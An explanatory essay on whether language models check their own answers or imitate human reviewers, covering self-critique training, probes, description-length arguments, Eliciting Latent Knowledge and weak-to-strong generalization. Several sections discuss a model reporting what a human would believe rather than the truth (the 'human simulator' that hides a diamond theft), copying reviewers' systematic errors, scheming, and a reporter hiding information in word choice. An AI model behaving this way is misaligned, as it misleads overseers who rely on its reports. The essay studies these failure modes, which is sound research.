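# Do language models verify or merely imitate human critics?

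## Two accounts of how a model criticises its own answer

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each token (a word or a piece of one) is to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write by repeating this step, adding one token at a time. The same process can produce a self-critique, which is a description of what is wrong with the model's own answer. People ask for self-critiques to catch mistakes, and developers also use them to train models further, so it matters how they are produced. The same self-critique, word for word, could come from checking the answer and finding an error, or from imitating what a human reviewer would probably write about such an answer.

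### Where the ability comes from

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which developers have the network predict the next token across a large body of text. After each batch, they adjust its parameters slightly so that the tokens that actually came next get a higher probability. A good deal of the text consists of people criticising things, such as marked homework, code reviews, referee reports and forum replies pointing out arithmetic mistakes. A model that predicts such text well can write criticism before anyone specifically trains it to.

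In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) used versions of Google's PaLM-2 that had only been pretrained. One problem asked for the price per razor when a pack of four costs four dollars, a second pack comes free, and the buyer has a two-dollar coupon. The model overlooked the free pack and answered 75 cents. When prompted with a few examples of criticism, the same model wrote that "the student" had applied the coupon properly but had missed the free pack, and it correctly put the price at 25 cents. The model was criticising its own answer in a teacher's voice, which it had perhaps picked up from the examples in the prompt.

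Next comes fine-tuning, which uses either examples or rewards. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) used examples. They collected critiques from hired reviewers and trained models to predict them, counting only the reviewers' words towards the training score. In training by reward, called reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, these are graded, and training makes attempts like the higher-graded ones more likely. The grade may come from human ratings or from an automatic test, such as comparing a final number with an answer key.

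Developers also mix the methods. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) has OpenAI's GPT-4o write critiques to train another model. The prompt casts GPT-4o as a science expert reviewing a student's solution and includes the correct answer. A critique is kept only if its final judgment agrees with a rule-based check. The check covers only the judgment, so a critique that reaches the same judgment through a bad argument is also kept.

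### One sum and three routes to the same sentence

Saunders and colleagues give an addition problem as an example. The correct sum is 505,579 + 900,050 = 1,405,629, and the model answered 1,505,629. Four tasks arise around it:

- Answering: from the question, produce a total.
- Giving a verdict: from the question and the answer, produce a bare judgment such as yes or no on whether the answer is correct.
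- Writing a critique: from the same two things, produce a sentence such as "the hundred-thousands digit should be 4".
- Revising: produce a new total, with or without a critique to work from.

A model can be good at one of these and poor at another. They also differ in how often guessing succeeds. On an even mix of right and wrong answers, random guessing gets half of the verdicts right. The critique has to pick one of seven digits and one of nine other values for it, so a random guess is right one time in 63.

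A model could arrive at "the hundred-thousands digit should be 4" by redoing the sum, or enough of it. Nothing carries over from the ten-thousands column, and 5 + 9 is 14, so the digit is 4.

The model could also be predicting what a teacher would say. Text in which someone replies to a wrong sum is common, and the reply often has the form "the such-and-such digit should be such-and-such". A model that predicts text well can produce that wording without doing any arithmetic and fill the blanks with whatever a teacher would most probably put there.

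The model could instead react to how the answer looks. The wrong digit, 5, is also the hundred-thousands digit of the first number, 505,579. Suppose that in the training examples a digit repeated in this way was often a mistake, and that most mistakes came from a stray carry, which makes a digit one too high. A model that had learned those two patterns would correctly point to the 5 and propose a 4 without doing the addition.

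The wording of a critique is a poor guide to whether the model checked its answer or imitated a human critic. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59. One internal path approximates the total while another computes its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people wrote, and had to learn to do arithmetic separately.

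### Checking, critic imitation and surface cues

Here *c* stands for whether an answer is correct, and *r* for what a reviewer would be expected to say about it. Checking is a computation whose result depends on *c*, so the result changes if the answer goes from right to wrong, even when *r* stays the same. Critic imitation is producing the critique or verdict that a human reviewer would be expected to give, so the output follows *r* and doesn't change if only *c* changes. A surface cue is a feature of the text, such as its length or two matching numbers, that correlates with correctness but doesn't establish it. A model can learn such cues by imitating reviewers who rely on them, or from an answer key with no reviewer involved.

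Checking an answer doesn't require solving the whole problem again. Casting out nines, an old test for sums, compares remainders after division by nine. The two numbers in the example leave remainders of 4 and 5, which add up to 9, so a correct total must leave 0. The model's answer leaves 1, so it is wrong, but the test doesn't show which digit is at fault. The test also misses any error that is a multiple of nine, such as the error from swapping two digits. It is still a partial check, because failing it proves that an answer is wrong, while being long or containing a repeated digit does not.

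Counting correct critiques is not enough to tell the two accounts apart. Developers look for reviewers who are mostly right, so *c* and *r* mostly agree in the training data. Wherever they agree, a model that follows *c* and a model that follows *r* write the same thing and earn the same score. An improvement in accuracy does not distinguish the accounts either. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judge their own solutions much more accurately after training on that task. One would expect this result whether the models had learned to check solutions or to predict what a good marker would say.

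The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the general problem in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. A model trained on human answers to questions could become what he calls the intended model, which answers from its own knowledge, or the instrumental model, which predicts what its human labellers would answer. Both do well on the training questions, but their answers differ on questions that the humans could not have answered by themselves. Which one results from training may depend on description length, roughly the number of bits needed to specify each model.

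The two accounts also overlap. To predict what a careful teacher will write under 1,505,629, a model has to find out which digit is wrong, and short of a lucky cue, that takes some arithmetic. A good enough imitation of a competent critic therefore includes a check. In the addition task the overlap is complete. Saunders and colleagues took their example critiques from a hand-written program that always computes the right total, so predicting that critic is the same task as checking the sum. The question of "verify or imitate" therefore often narrows to whether the model's computation includes a check, and which determines the critique when the check and the expected reviewer disagree.

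### Cases where the predictions differ

An experiment can provide evidence only if it includes answers for which *c* and *r* differ, or for which a cue is misleading. Studies repeatedly use four kinds of such answers.

| Case | A model that checks | A model that imitates reviewers | A model that follows surface cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error that reviewers miss | objects | approves | approves, unless the error looks odd |
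| A correct answer submitted with a request for flaws | finds none | supplies one | depends on how the answer looks |
| A fact that nobody has reviewed | judges correctly if it has learned the fact | has no past reviews to draw on | guesses from what sounds plausible |
| An error that leaves the text consistent | objects | objects if the expected reviewer would recalculate | approves |

Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries containing a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other reviewers found the flaw 27% of the time when working unaided and 45% of the time when shown up to eight model-written critiques. Either checking or imitation could explain this gain. The model had learned from the same pool of reviewers, and eight draws from an imitation of that pool should also find more flaws than one person does. A sharper test would need errors that almost no reviewer catches.

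A request for flaws presupposes that there are some, and reviewers will often supply them. In training for the addition task, every example critique concerned a wrong answer, so the model never saw a critic decline to name a flaw. It may therefore invent a flaw in a correct sum even if it has checked the sum and found it correct. Asking separately for a verdict is a fairer test of whether the model checks answers, because the example verdicts covered right and wrong answers in equal numbers.

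Researchers can invent facts that nobody has reviewed. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) made up statements such as "Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari" and trained models on ten paraphrases of each. The training text contained no questions about the facts, yet the models learned to accept the right cure and reject a wrong one. Remembered criticism cannot account for this, because no reviewer had ever assessed these facts. A model that imitates critics might still predict what a reviewer who had read the same sentences would say, but it would have to use its own knowledge of the fact to do so, and the two accounts would overlap again.

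The last case tests whether a model relies on cues. *The Validation Gap* (2025) uses worked solutions in which the same wrong number appears as the result of the arithmetic and as the final answer. In the running example, such a solution would add the two numbers, get 1,505,629 and give that as the total. A model that only compares the two figures will mark the solution correct. The case is less useful for ruling out imitation, because a human reviewer who redid the sum would also object.

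### Probes, activation patching and AUROC

Researchers cannot settle some of these cases from behaviour alone, so they also look inside the model. For each token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, that researchers can record and alter.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a property from a model's activations. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, three-digit sums such as 327 + 471 and recorded its activations at the equals sign, just before the answer. One probe learned to read the first digit the model was about to write, and another learned to read the first digit of the true total. In the late layers, each was right about nine times in ten, although half of the model's answers were wrong. When the two readings disagree, the model is probably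 about to make an error. Sun and colleagues think the second probe had not simply learned to add, because probes could read the two input numbers almost perfectly at layer 5, while the true total became readable only much deeper in the network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a successful probe shows that the information is present but not whether the model uses it.

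Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and sees whether the output changes. In one such experiment, Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Replacing the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. For the addition example, one run would contain 1,405,629 and the other 1,505,629, and the researcher would look for the activations that change the model's verdict. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying from the clean run into the corrupted one shows what restores a behaviour, while copying the other way shows what breaks it. If nothing breaks, the component may still matter, because networks often carry the same information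 along several paths.

AUROC is the probability that a score, such as a probe's output, ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a probe for errors gives three wrong answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two right answers scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

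A high AUROC can still come from surface cues. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that solutions are wrong more often when they are long or when the model writes them with low confidence, so a probe has to outperform measures that don't use the activations. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with a text classifier on mathematics problems. The probe used activations from the first step of the model's written reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be wrong, and reached an AUROC of 0.79. The classifier, which used only the words of that step, reached 0.59. The gap suggests that the activations hold information that the text does not show. The amount is uncertain because the 95% interval for the probe runs from 0.63 to 0.84, and because the text classifier relied on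 word frequencies, so a better classifier using the same words might close part of the gap.

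## Which is simpler to learn: checking the answer or predicting the critic

When reviewers are always right, a model that checks answers and a model that imitates the reviewers earn the same score, so something else must determine which one training produces. The usual candidate is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find functions with short descriptions among those that fit the data. If training has this bias, one could try to predict the outcome from which model takes fewer bits to describe.

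### Counting the bits

The accounting comes from data compression. Suppose Ann and Bob both have a pile of answers, but only Ann has the reviewers' verdicts, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She could send one bit per verdict. She could also send a program that predicts the verdicts, followed by whatever Bob needs to correct its predictions. The cost of this two-part code is:

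total bits = bits for the model + bits for the labels given the model

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) write the total as *L*(*p*) + Σ −log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *L*(*p*) is the length of the model *p* and the sum runs over all examples, each with an input *x* and a label *y*. With logarithms to base 2, a label takes 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, 5 bits if it was 1/32, and almost none if it was close to 1.

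The model's description has a fixed length, while the number of bits needed to send the labels grows with the number of labels. A short, rough model therefore gives the smallest total when there are few labels, and a longer, more accurate one does when there are many. For example, a surface cue might take 100 bits to describe and leave 0.6 bits to send per label, while a check might take 1,000 bits and leave nothing to send. The check takes 900 more bits to describe but saves 0.6 bits per label, so its total is shorter after 1,500 labels.

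If reviewers are always right, checking the answer and imitating the reviewers give the same verdicts. Which is simpler to learn then depends only on the lengths of the two models, however many verdicts there are.

### Christiano's case that imitation is shorter

In 2021 Christiano imagined a model that watches several days of video and answers questions about what happens next, such as whether someone will take the train home tonight. People answer some of the questions to provide training labels. Christiano argued that training may favour the instrumental model, which predicts those people's answers, over the intended model. The argument has five premises:

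1. Both models need the same world model, meaning an internal description of what is going on that is good enough to predict what comes next.
2. A good enough world model also describes people, including the people who label the data.
3. The instrumental model needs little beyond that, only a pointer to the part of the world model that predicts what the labellers will write.
4. The intended model needs rules for translating the world model into natural language, and the meanings of words take many bits to spell out.
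5. Of two models that fit the labels equally well, training tends to find the one with the shorter description.

In Christiano's illustration, the world model takes *N* bits (a trillion), the instrumental head takes 1,000 and the intended head takes 10,000. (A head is the last part of a network, which turns the shared internal computation into an answer.) Both models include the same *N* bits, so their totals differ by 9,000 bits however large *N* is. If each extra bit halves the chance that training finds a model, the instrumental model is 2^9,000 times as likely.

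For a language model that criticises its own answers, the second premise looks stronger than in the video example, because the pretraining text includes so many reviews. The fourth premise looks weaker, because a pretrained model has already learned a lot about putting things into words, and a verdict needs only a yes or a no. The figure of 10,000 bits for the intended head could therefore be far too high.

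Christiano also proposed a way to remove the instrumental model's advantage. The intended model contains two descriptions of language, one in its translation rules and one in its description of people who speak the language. Christiano wanted the translation rules to supply part of the information needed to describe the speakers. His proposal trains one network with two heads in two stages.

The first stage specifies both heads and half of the world model, leaving out the facts about how humans answer questions. That takes *N*/2 + 11,000 bits. The second stage fills in the other half, which would normally take *N*/2 bits and bring the total to *N* + 11,000, more than either model alone requires. But the second stage accepts only versions of the world model in which the two heads agree on the training questions. Most imaginable humans would not use language correctly, so agreement is rare.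 If a random description of humans is as likely to get language right as a random intended head, about one version in 2^10,000 passes. Choosing among the versions that pass therefore takes 10,000 fewer bits. The total is then (*N*/2 + 11,000) + (*N*/2 − 10,000) = *N* + 1,000, the same as for the instrumental model.

At best this produces a tie. To break it, Christiano suggested adding questions that ordinary labellers get wrong but a slower, better-equipped labelling process gets right. This would rule out a head that predicts ordinary labellers. A head that predicts the better process would still fit the data, but Christiano guessed that it would take 2,000 bits to specify, which is enough to make the intended head simpler.

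Christiano acknowledged that the proposal needs labels that never contradict the intended model, and that the search in the second stage takes a lot of computation. The network could also make the heads agree by copying one onto the other, which limits the possible saving to the complexity of the intended head. Christiano wrote soon afterwards, in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, that the attempt had probably not succeeded, but was fairly optimistic that some approach could deal with label errors and with the advantage of reusing a model of humans. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the proposal with Christiano, found many more problems in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* and patched some of them.

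### The human simulator and the direct translator

Later that year, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) recast the problem with an AI that guards a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show after a series of actions, and another, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. A thief might take the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera that shows it still in place. A reporter called the direct translator would read the theft from the predictor's internal state and report it. A reporter called the human simulator would work out what a person watching the video would believe, and answer that the diamond is safe. The direct translator corresponds to the intended model, and the human simulator to the instrumental model.

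In Christiano's earlier argument, the world model already included a description of humans, so that description added no extra length. Here, the simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, so it has to contain the human way of reasoning itself. The translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. A penalty on description length would therefore seem to favour the translator.

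Christiano and colleagues reply with a counterexample. The simulator's size is fixed because it depends on the human, but the dictionary's size depends on the predictor. If the predictor describes a room in terms of atoms or fields, the dictionary's rule for translating this into "three people are in the room" may be very long. It could grow with the predictor until it is longer than the simulator.

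Which is simpler to learn depends on how much the model's internal concepts differ from the reviewers', and on whether the model can reuse its description of reviewers. In the addition example, the concepts probably differ little, since the model's concept of a digit is much the same as the reviewer's. The difference is harder to estimate for a judgment such as whether an argument is convincing.

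Christiano and colleagues found more promise in penalizing computation time. For each question, the simulator has to reason through the human's picture of the situation, while the translator can look up much of what it needs because the predictor has already done the reasoning. This advantage may grow with the predictor. The penalty fails if the training questions require only easy reasoning, because the simulator's running time is then a small constant, while translating from a large predictor can still take a long time. Very hard questions don't automatically help either. For example, the translator might be as unable as a person to read an encrypted message. The training set would need questions that are slow to simulate but that the translator can still answer. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out building such a set, and they considered this counterexample much more hopeful than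 the earlier ones.

In self-critique, the effect of a time penalty depends on the reviewer being imitated. If the reviewer carefully redoes a long calculation, the model must redo it too in order to predict them, whereas a model checking an answer it has just produced may be able to reuse some of its own work. The penalty may therefore favour checking. But a reviewer who skims the answer takes little time to simulate, perhaps less than any real check, so the penalty would favour imitation.

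In early 2022 the organisation behind the report offered prizes for better training methods. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals, grouped by the counterexamples that defeat them:

- Some proposals reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since the simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. A simulator can pass by using that state as a source of random numbers and picking any story that fits the video.
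- Others try to recognise the simulator by its resemblance to a model of human behaviour. Training could find a scrambled simulator that no longer resembles one.
- Others reward answers that help a second AI. A reporter can hide useful information in its choice of words, whatever the answer means.
- Others compress the predictor's state until it no longer reveals what a human would believe. The best compression may itself work by simulating the human and discarding everything the human would not understand.
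- Others train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, starting with one simple enough that honest translation is easy. If a stronger predictor begins to represent the world in a new way, adding a simulator for the new part may be easier than extending the dictionary.

Several of these counterexamples assume that simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, which is the point in dispute. They also apply a demanding standard, that a method must work in every case one can construct. A counterexample shows that a method can fail, but gives little evidence of how often it would. Several of them are much less convincing for verdicts on sums, where translation should be short.

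### Why checking may be almost free

*A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* also describes the opposing hope, that there is some simple way to get from what a model knows to an honest answer and that training will find it. For example, a model that can add already has a procedure for 505,579 + 900,050. To judge a proposed total, it only has to learn to compare that total with its own result and write yes or no. To imitate a competent reviewer, it needs the same procedure and also has to know how the reviewer's judgments differ from the truth, so by this reasoning imitation can't be simpler than checking.

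Sun and colleagues' probes could usually read the first digit of the true total even when the model was about to get it wrong. This is some evidence that the model already has some of the information it needs to check the answer. If other tasks are similar, models have part of what checking requires before anyone trains them on critiques.

Marty and colleagues suggest that a rule that would be long to describe from scratch may be short to describe as a change to a pretrained model, because pretraining has already stored a good deal of structure in the network. They present this as an implication of their theory, but their experiments start from untrained networks. The same reasoning applies to imitation as well as checking, since pretraining on human text also stores structure about reviewers. The simpler one to learn is whichever needs the smaller change to the pretrained model.

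The argument applies only to answers that the model could work out or test. Some tests are short even when solving the problem is not. For example, casting out nines checks arithmetic in a few lines. When the model can neither solve a question nor test an answer to it, it has no procedure to reuse, and predicting the critic may be the best it can do. The balance between checking and predicting therefore probably varies between tasks, and perhaps between easy and hard questions within a task.

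### When reviewers make predictable mistakes

The comparison so far assumed that every label is correct. Suppose instead that reviewers predictably pass totals in which two digits have swapped places. Suppose also that the checking model is shorter, at 1,000 bits against 10,000 for the imitating model. Only the imitating model predicts these mistaken verdicts. If the checking model gives each of them a probability of 1/32, each adds 5 bits to its total. After *k* such labels the totals are 1,000 + 5*k* for checking and 10,000 for imitation, so imitation has the smaller total once *k* exceeds 1,800.

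The calculation leaves out the bits needed to encode correct labels, which is about 0.05 per label for a model that assigns a 1 in 32 chance to a mistake. If one label in 32 really is a mistake, including these bits lowers the crossover to about 1,400 mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues claim more strongly that if the human ever makes a mistake, training favors the human simulator, which copies the mistake. This is right when the two models are equally long. If the model that checks the answer is 9,000 bits shorter, training favors it at first, but the extra bits needed to encode the human's mistakes grow with the data and eventually exceed 9,000. With Christiano's own figures, the simulator is shorter from the beginning, and mistakes only increase its advantage.

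The imitation gains nothing from mistakes that reviewers make at random, because it can't predict them any better than the check can. If reviewers miss swapped digits half the time, with no pattern to which ones they miss, the imitation needs 1 bit for each verdict on a total with swapped digits. One missed swap and one caught swap together need 2 bits under the imitation and about 5 under the check. The saving falls to 3 bits per mistake, and the crossover moves to 3,000 mistakes.

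Training could also find a mixture. A model might check the total and then apply one exception, which is to pass totals with two swapped digits. Suppose the exception takes 200 bits. In the version where reviewers always miss the swap, the totals are:

| Predictable mistakes in the labels | Check only | Full imitation | Check with an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,200 |
| 40 | 1,200 | 10,000 | 1,200 |
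| 1,800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 16,000 | 10,000 | 1,200 |

The mixture overtakes the plain check after 40 mistakes, long before full imitation becomes worthwhile. It contains a real check but gives the reviewer's verdict wherever the exception applies. Label errors could therefore change a model's verdicts without removing its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Experiments with deliberately flawed supervisors can test whether trained models behave this way.

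Training on written critiques favors imitation even when reviewers make no mistakes. A reader's comment on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* points out that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and that the model has to produce the wording the human would choose, which probably takes a fairly good understanding of how the human thinks. Suppose that knowing the reviewers' habits saves half a bit per word. A 20-word critique then saves 10 bits, and 900 critiques offset a 9,000-bit difference in complexity. Christiano suggested comparing two answers instead of training on the exact wording, and adjusting the model only when one answer is unambiguously worse. Even without that remedy, a model could imitate the phrasing of "the such-and-such digit should be such-and-such" and still fill in the blanks by checking.

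### Does training favour short descriptions?

These calculations all assume that training tends to find short descriptions. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025) tested this assumption on functions that take seven bits and return one, a setting small enough to analyse in detail. Each function has 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 zeros and ones describes it completely, and there are 2^128 such functions, about 3 × 10^38.

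The researchers set the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function each setting produced. They measured a function's complexity, *K*, by how far a standard compression method could shorten the string representing it. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. A function's probability falls roughly exponentially with its complexity, as 2^(−*aK* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are constants.

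Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and choosing one at random gives chance performance on the other half. The trained networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple. To see whether simplicity bias was the reason, they weakened it by starting from parameters with a wider spread. These networks still fitted the training half perfectly but made many more errors on the other half when the target was simple. For very complex targets, both kinds of network did badly.

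The weakened networks still made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. That preference was not strong enough, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. The calculations about critics therefore depend on a preference for simplicity strong enough to offset that growth.

The experiment by Marty and colleagues comes closer to the choice between checking and imitation, because it gives a network several ways to predict the same label. The network has to classify a handwritten digit as above or below 5. It can use the digit's shape, its colour, or a small watermark from a large set of patterns. Colour is simpler to learn than shape but predicts the label less reliably. The watermarks are the most complex of the three but predict the training labels best.

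To measure description length, the researchers trained a network on growing amounts of data and recorded how many bits it needed to encode each new batch of labels before it trained on that batch. They estimated the length of the learned rule by adding up the bits each batch needed beyond the final level. They did this separately for each feature, shuffling the others so that they carried no information, and computed how much data it should take for the two-part code to switch from one feature to another. Then they trained fresh networks on all the features together. The predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976, where 1 would be a perfect linear match.

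With more data, the networks shifted from relying on colour to relying on shape in one set of experiments, and from shape to a watermark in another. The second shift resembles what label errors would do to a critic. Shape, like correctness, is a rule that holds everywhere, while the watermark is a complicated pattern that fits the training labels even better, much like a reviewer's habits. More data of the same kind made the networks less reliable on new data where the watermarks no longer helped.

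This result is the best direct support here for the crossover calculation, but it comes from a small artificial task. The networks switched gradually around the predicted points, as expected if they can use two features at once. The measure of length is based on how quickly a network learns a rule, so it is less surprising that networks pick the "shorter" rule first. Measuring each feature separately and then predicting the point of change is still a real test.

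### Objections to counting and to simplicity

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue against predicting what training will produce by counting the possible models. They are responding to people who have used such counts to predict that AIs will scheme, meaning pretend to share their developers' aims. The same objection applies if we count models instead of bits here, and conclude that training will probably produce a model that merely pleases the reviewer because far more models would please a reviewer than would be right. Belrose and Pope's example is a network that learns four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. Almost none of the functions that fit the 992 examples get even half of the other problems right, so by this reasoning the network should fail on new sums, but real networks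 do learn to generalise.

The example also defeats the counting argument for critics, but not an argument from simplicity bias, which is one explanation of why networks generalise at all. Belrose and Pope object to the simplicity argument separately. They argue that if "simple" means "short in a language that gives short codes to likely hypotheses", then calling a model simple only repeats that it is likely, and intuitions about simplicity can't show which model training will find. On this view, the figures of 1,000 and 10,000 bits express a guess about the outcome and aren't independent evidence for it.

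They also mention measurements showing that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little. Exact checking fits this tendency poorly, because changing one digit of a total makes a right answer wrong. Judging how plausible an answer looks fits it better, and so does predicting a reviewer who skims, but not one who recalculates. If the tendency is strong, networks could learn to rely on surface cues even when an exact check would be shorter to write down.

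Description length also depends on the coding language. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for a task differ by at most the length of a translator between the languages. That limit holds for every task, but it can be thousands of bits, so a gap of 9,000 may shrink or change sign when the language changes. The two sets of figures in the worked examples amount to different choices of language, with short descriptions for references to people in Christiano's and for arithmetic in the other.

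*Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes a related objection to Mingard and colleagues. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction gives longer programs less prior probability, and some researchers treat the preferences of neural networks as a stand-in for this universal measure of simplicity. *Solomonoff induction* argues that the comparison is not very useful and may not be meaningful, because a network's preferences are particular assumptions built into that network. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) likewise argues that a hidden bias towards simplicity does not fully explain generalisation. An argument about critics would still need a reason to think that what is simple for a network is also correct.

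Theoretical work has begun to connect a network's weight norm, a measure of the overall size of its parameters, with standard measures of complexity. Developers often keep this norm small during training. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that minimising it strongly favours functions that a short program can compute. The paper also describes a result by Jacot (2025) that ties the norm to circuit size, which counts elementary operations. Because a short program can take a long time to run, a bias towards small circuits acts more like the penalty on computation time that Christiano and colleagues found promising than a bias towards short programs does.

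Even if the norm matched program length perfectly, it would only identify the best solution, and gradient descent, the usual training method, may not find it. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters a little at a time, and there may be no series of small improvements that leads to a short program. In the seven-bit experiments, Mingard and colleagues found that gradient descent reached roughly the same functions as random sampling among parameters that fit the data, and about as often. That is reassuring for small networks that start from random parameters. But a model that learns to write critiques starts from pretrained parameters, which already contain some machinery for solving problems and some for predicting reviewers. Early training may strengthen whichever already gives better predictions.

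Researchers could replace the invented figures with measurements by applying Marty and colleagues' method to a pretrained language model. They would train two copies of the model on verdicts about the same answers, one using verdicts from an answer key and the other using verdicts from reviewers with known blind spots. They would then compare how many excess bits each copy accumulates before its predictions stop improving.

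## Do models copy the mistakes of their human teachers

A model that imitates its teachers should repeat their mistakes, unlike one that checks answers. To test this, researchers need cases where they know both the right answer and what the teacher would say. Studying human teachers this way is slow and expensive, so the best-known experiment used small language models as the teachers.

### A strong student with a weak teacher

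At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained large language models on labels from much smaller ones. They were concerned with a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves, and the small models stood in for the people. Using pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, they took three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. These labels contain the small model's mistakes.
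2. They trained a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the small model and the well-taught large one the student had closed:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (well-taught copy − teacher)

Each term is an accuracy measured against correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the well-taught copy 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of it.

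On 22 sets of language questions, including tests of sentiment and common sense, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students could recover over 40% when the teacher was only a little smaller, but almost nothing with the smallest teachers. On the third task, predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10%. This task is the most like criticism, since the model has to judge an existing answer.

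The students copied some of their teachers' mistakes. On yes-or-no questions, a student that was always right would agree with its teacher as often as the teacher was right. Burns and colleagues often found agreement well above that level. For example, if a teacher is right on 70 questions out of 100 and the student agrees with it on 80, they must share at least 10 wrong answers.

Two models can also get the same question wrong independently because it is hard. Changes in accuracy during training are better evidence of copying. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples, as it began to fit the teacher's mistakes. On the language questions, stopping training at peak accuracy would have raised the share recovered by 15 percentage points, though finding the peak requires the correct labels.

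Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues reduced copying further by adding a term to the training score that rewards confident predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched its training labels.

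The small models that taught these students may have been unusually hard to imitate, because pretraining text contains a great deal about how people make mistakes and very little about how small language models do. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may copy human mistakes more easily than these students copied the mistakes of small models.

### Which mistakes the student inherits

The bit-counting argument implies that an imitator gains only from mistakes it can predict. Burns and colleagues tested something close to this with simple classifiers that read a language model's activations on science questions. In one version, the teacher used only some of the activations and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce every one of the teacher's mistakes, and it ended up hardly more accurate than the teacher. In another version, they flipped the same share of labels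 at random, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to a predictable teacher's labels, the student dropped the random mistakes but kept the systematic ones, so it was about as accurate as the teacher had been before the flips.

Those students were plain classifiers trained to fit their labels. They were more accurate than the noisy labels because random label flips cancel out over many examples. Outperforming a teacher is therefore weak evidence of checking.

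Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out the mathematics for students that can represent only certain patterns and fit those as closely as possible. In the simplest case,

student's error = error with correct labels + the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent

where each error is a mean squared error. The rest of the teacher's error drops out. Li and Cai give an example with two groups of teachers that have the same average error, 5. The student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other, depending on whether the largest mistakes fall among the patterns that the student can represent. A reviewer's accuracy is thus not enough to predict what a critic will inherit. Language models can probably represent human habits very well, which suggests that they would inherit the mistakes reviewers make regularly and lose many of the careless slips.

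*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical reasons for not training the student too long, since it then overfits the weak labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies teachers and data with systematic biases. It proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident, which resembles OpenAI's confidence term. Theorists are still working out why students surpass their teachers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that earlier explanations give the student some advantage, such as greater capacity or an early stop to training, and questions whether it needs one.

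### Models that err when the prompt mentions Bob

A model could also give its teacher's wrong verdict while still holding the information needed for the right one. To study this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned 96 models to give correct verdicts when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a mistaken rule when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a total only if its first digit is one too high, so for 505,579 + 900,050, Alice accepts 1,405,629 and Bob accepts 2,405,629. In some other tasks, Bob relies on a surface cue, such as calling a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

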